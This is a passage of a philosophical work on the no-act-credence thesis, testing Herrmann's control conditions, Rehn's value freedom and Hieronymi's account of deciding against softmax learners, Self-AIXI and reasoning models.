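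The diner in the earlier example expects one bottle of red in ten to be corked. She asks the waiter about tonight's bottle, and she thinks he is equally likely to tell her the truth or not to hear her. She will order the white if he says the red is corked, and the red otherwise. While she waits, her credence that she will order the white is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If he tells her the bottle is corked, it rises to 1.

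The strong version of Herrmann's condition requires two things:

1. For each option, there is something the agent might learn that would make that option the most desirable, and on learning it the agent would be certain to take that option. (For the diner's red, hearing nothing is enough.)
2. Nothing the agent might learn makes an option the most desirable without also making the agent certain to take it.

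Suppose a companion who could not hear the waiter were ordering for both of them. Learning about the cork would not change the diner's credence that they would get the white, so the order would correctly fail the test.

While the diner waits for the waiter, she has credences of 0.95 and 0.05 in her two orders, and Herrmann regards the waiting as part of her deliberation. He agrees with Levi that she is certain of her act once she has learned everything she is going to learn. Levi could reply that while she waits she is forecasting a later choice, which he always allowed. Herrmann and Levi disagree about when choosing begins and whether anything is left to choose at the end. Herrmann thinks nothing is, and he accepts that on his view we may be only what Levi calls rational automata.

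Herrmann sets a weaker condition for an agent with partial control. Learning a fact that favours an option must make the agent more likely to take that option than the fact alone would, and must not make any other option more likely. He interprets the runner with a record of broken resolutions as such a case.

A softmax learner seems certain to pass, since its action probabilities rise with its value estimates by construction. Suppose the temperature is 1, act a is worth 1, and act b is worth 2 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Half the time, a sensor reports b's value before the agent acts. When it reports nothing, the agent uses b's expected value, 0.2.

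| Sensor's report | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|
| b is worth 2 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| No report | 0.690 | 0.310 |
| b is worth 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

If b is worth 2, the agent does b with probability 0.521, averaged over cases with and without a sensor report. When the sensor reports the value, the probability is 0.731, so the report makes the better act more likely. The weak condition also holds for a, though only narrowly when there is no report (0.690 against 0.687 overall). The strong condition fails because no report makes either act certain.

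These probabilities satisfy the weak condition, but they are not the learner's credences. Herrmann's test applies to what an agent believes about itself, including what it might learn and what it would do next. An ordinary learner stores its current policy and has no beliefs about the sensor's next report or its own response. Anyone who knew the algorithm could calculate every figure above, and would conclude that the learner's acts respond to their value. We could conclude that the learner *takes itself* to be in control only if we added a component that made the same calculation and treated the answers as forecasts.

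Self-AIXI already forecasts its own acts, but its forecasts do not always pass Herrmann's test. After the 98 choices of L in the earlier example, its self-model gave R a probability of 0.01, and this did not change when the agent learned that R was now worth more. By this test, the agent does not regard the choice as under its control, although it goes on to choose R. If the self-model included how the agent actually chooses, it would come to predict that the agent takes whichever act is worth more, and its probabilities would then track desirability.

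Passing the test does not establish that a system controls the act, and Herrmann leaves open whether passing is sufficient. If the diner's companion shares her tastes and can hear the waiter, her credences about his order will track what she finds desirable, though she has no say in his choice. A forecaster that merely shares an agent's values could pass in the same way.

An agent with complete control can also fail the condition as Herrmann states it. If the softmax agent's temperature falls to zero, it takes b only when the sensor reports that b is worth 2. In Jeffrey's theory, an act is as desirable as the news that one will perform it, so before any report b has a desirability of 2 and a has a desirability of 1. But if no report comes, the agent does a, so the most desirable act is certain not to happen and the agent fails both conditions. Herrmann mentions using causal probabilities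 and causal values instead, but leaves this for future work. That change would deal with both problems, because the companion's order does not depend on the diner's hearing the waiter, and b's value before any report would be 0.2.

### How far people resemble learners

People may themselves be reinforcement learners, though Sripada calls it an open empirical question whether humans have this architecture. He points to reinforcement learning models of economic choice, bodily movement, attention and deliberation. In the models of deliberation, the acts that an agent learns to select include steps of thought. If those models are right, a reinforcement learner can deliberate, but this would not show that every reinforcement learner does. The two-act softmax agent takes no steps of thought before it acts, so its behavior is more like habit than like a person making up her mind.

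Rehn (2021), in *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that our sense of being free comes from learning. A learner that receives a reward has to work out which of its earlier acts earned it. Many algorithms give more credit to recent acts, or equal credit to all of them, as AlphaGo does with the moves of a game. A more efficient learner would use a model of the world to estimate whether it would still have received the reward if it had acted differently. To do this, it would have to imagine making choices it did not make, and Rehn thinks we mistake this useful fiction for a power to act without causes.

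He also proposes *value freedom*, a measure of how free a choice seems. It is the entropy of the probabilities that the softmax formula gives the agent's actions based on their values. This entropy is the average information, in bits, that an observer would gain by seeing the choice. Value freedom is 1 bit for two equally good options and 0.84 bits for options with values of 1 and 0. It approaches zero when someone threatens to push you off a cliff unless you raise your arm.

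Rehn's measure can be positive even for a deterministic agent, so it cannot measure the agent's uncertainty about its act. A greedy agent that values a at 1 and the alternative at 0 will certainly do a, yet its value freedom is 0.84 bits. The 0.731 in that calculation indicates only how close the two options are in value, and is neither a chance nor a credence. The measure also depends on the unit of reward, a problem that Rehn acknowledges and sets aside. Doubling both values lowers the freedom to 0.53 bits, although the choice is the same.

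Rehn's account of credit assignment is more relevant to the thesis. A learner that works this way has to treat the acts it rejected as things it could have done, which is close to what Levi's weak thesis asks of a deliberator. But it does this after acting, and it only has to suppose that it acted otherwise, not assign that a probability. The resemblance Rehn describes between people and learners therefore doesn't imply that the learner has credences about its own acts.

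### Decisions as answers to questions

Hieronymi's account makes the gap look wider, though she does not discuss machines. On her account, when I predict, I use evidence to settle whether I *will* do something, and when I decide, I settle whether *to* do it using considerations that I take to count for or against it. She imagines neuroscientists who control her thoughts through a chip in her brain and assure her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but her prediction will not make her walk. If she is to walk intentionally, the scientists must also make her decide to.

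In a pretrained language model, by contrast, the prediction directly produces the next word, and no further step decides whether to write it. If a decision must be more than a prediction, a model that only predicts in this way never decides anything. On Hieronymi's view, no amount of predicting adds up to deciding, so the model would not be deciding even if an action were just a self-fulfilling belief.

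Hieronymi's requirement for having reasons is weaker than one might expect, however. A person can treat a consideration as counting in favour of an act without believing that it does, as long as she uses it in settling whether to act. A softmax learner uses its estimate of a's value in selecting a, so the difficulty is whether it settles a *question*. Hieronymi adds that someone who has decided to walk will usually build the walk into the rest of her plans. The learner does not plan around its choice. It draws an act, carries it out and computes new probabilities for the next one.

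Reasoning models are harder to exclude. They write out considerations, reach an answer and continue from it. Whether the considerations settle the answer varies from case to case. Where a probe could read the answer from the activations before any reasoning, the written reasons probably did not settle it. In the cases Scalena and colleagues selected, altering the numbers in the reasoning usually changed the answer. A system that works like this uses what it has written to settle what it will say. I see no principled reason in Hieronymi's account to deny that it could be deciding, although one could still doubt that it understands the question.

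That would not help a defender of the thesis, because Hieronymi thinks a person can be certain of her act and still decide on it. If Hieronymi is right and machines can decide, the thesis fails for both machines and people.

### A thesis that fails and a thesis that does not apply

The no-act-credence thesis applies only to agents that deliberate. A machine that does not deliberate is therefore not a counterexample, whatever probabilities it has, and the thesis remains as plausible for people as it was before. Similarly, if someone who is not on a jury discusses the trial at home, she does not break the rule that jurors should not do so, or show that it is a bad rule.

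To refute the thesis, a machine would have to deliberate, have a credence in the act it was choosing, and be no worse off for having that credence, by the thesis's own standard. The softmax learner has no such credence, so we do not need to decide whether it deliberates. Self-AIXI does have one. If comparing options and rejecting the worse ones is deliberation, Self-AIXI is a prima facie counterexample to the strong thesis, subject to Levi's point about the Moment of Truth. If deliberation requires answerability for one's acts, the thesis does not apply to Self-AIXI.

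A defender of the thesis should not decide whether a machine deliberates by checking whether it has credences about its own acts. If having them were enough to show that a system was not deliberating, no possible machine or person could be a counterexample, and the thesis would be true by definition. The defender needs a different criterion for deliberation, such as control, responsibility or responsiveness to reasons, that we could apply before knowing what the system predicts about itself.

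On one reading, the thesis could be false of machines but true of people. Liu and Price suggest that choosing may take up all of a person's attention. A machine with two processors need not share that limit, since it could deliberate with one and forecast its choice with the other. Such a machine would refute the claim that *every* deliberator lacks act credences. But Liu and Price's main argument rests on the transparency of a deliberator's view of its own act. A second processor would not change that unless it also shared responsibility for the choice, in which case Liu and Price would count it as part of the agent and expect the gap in the agent's credences to return.
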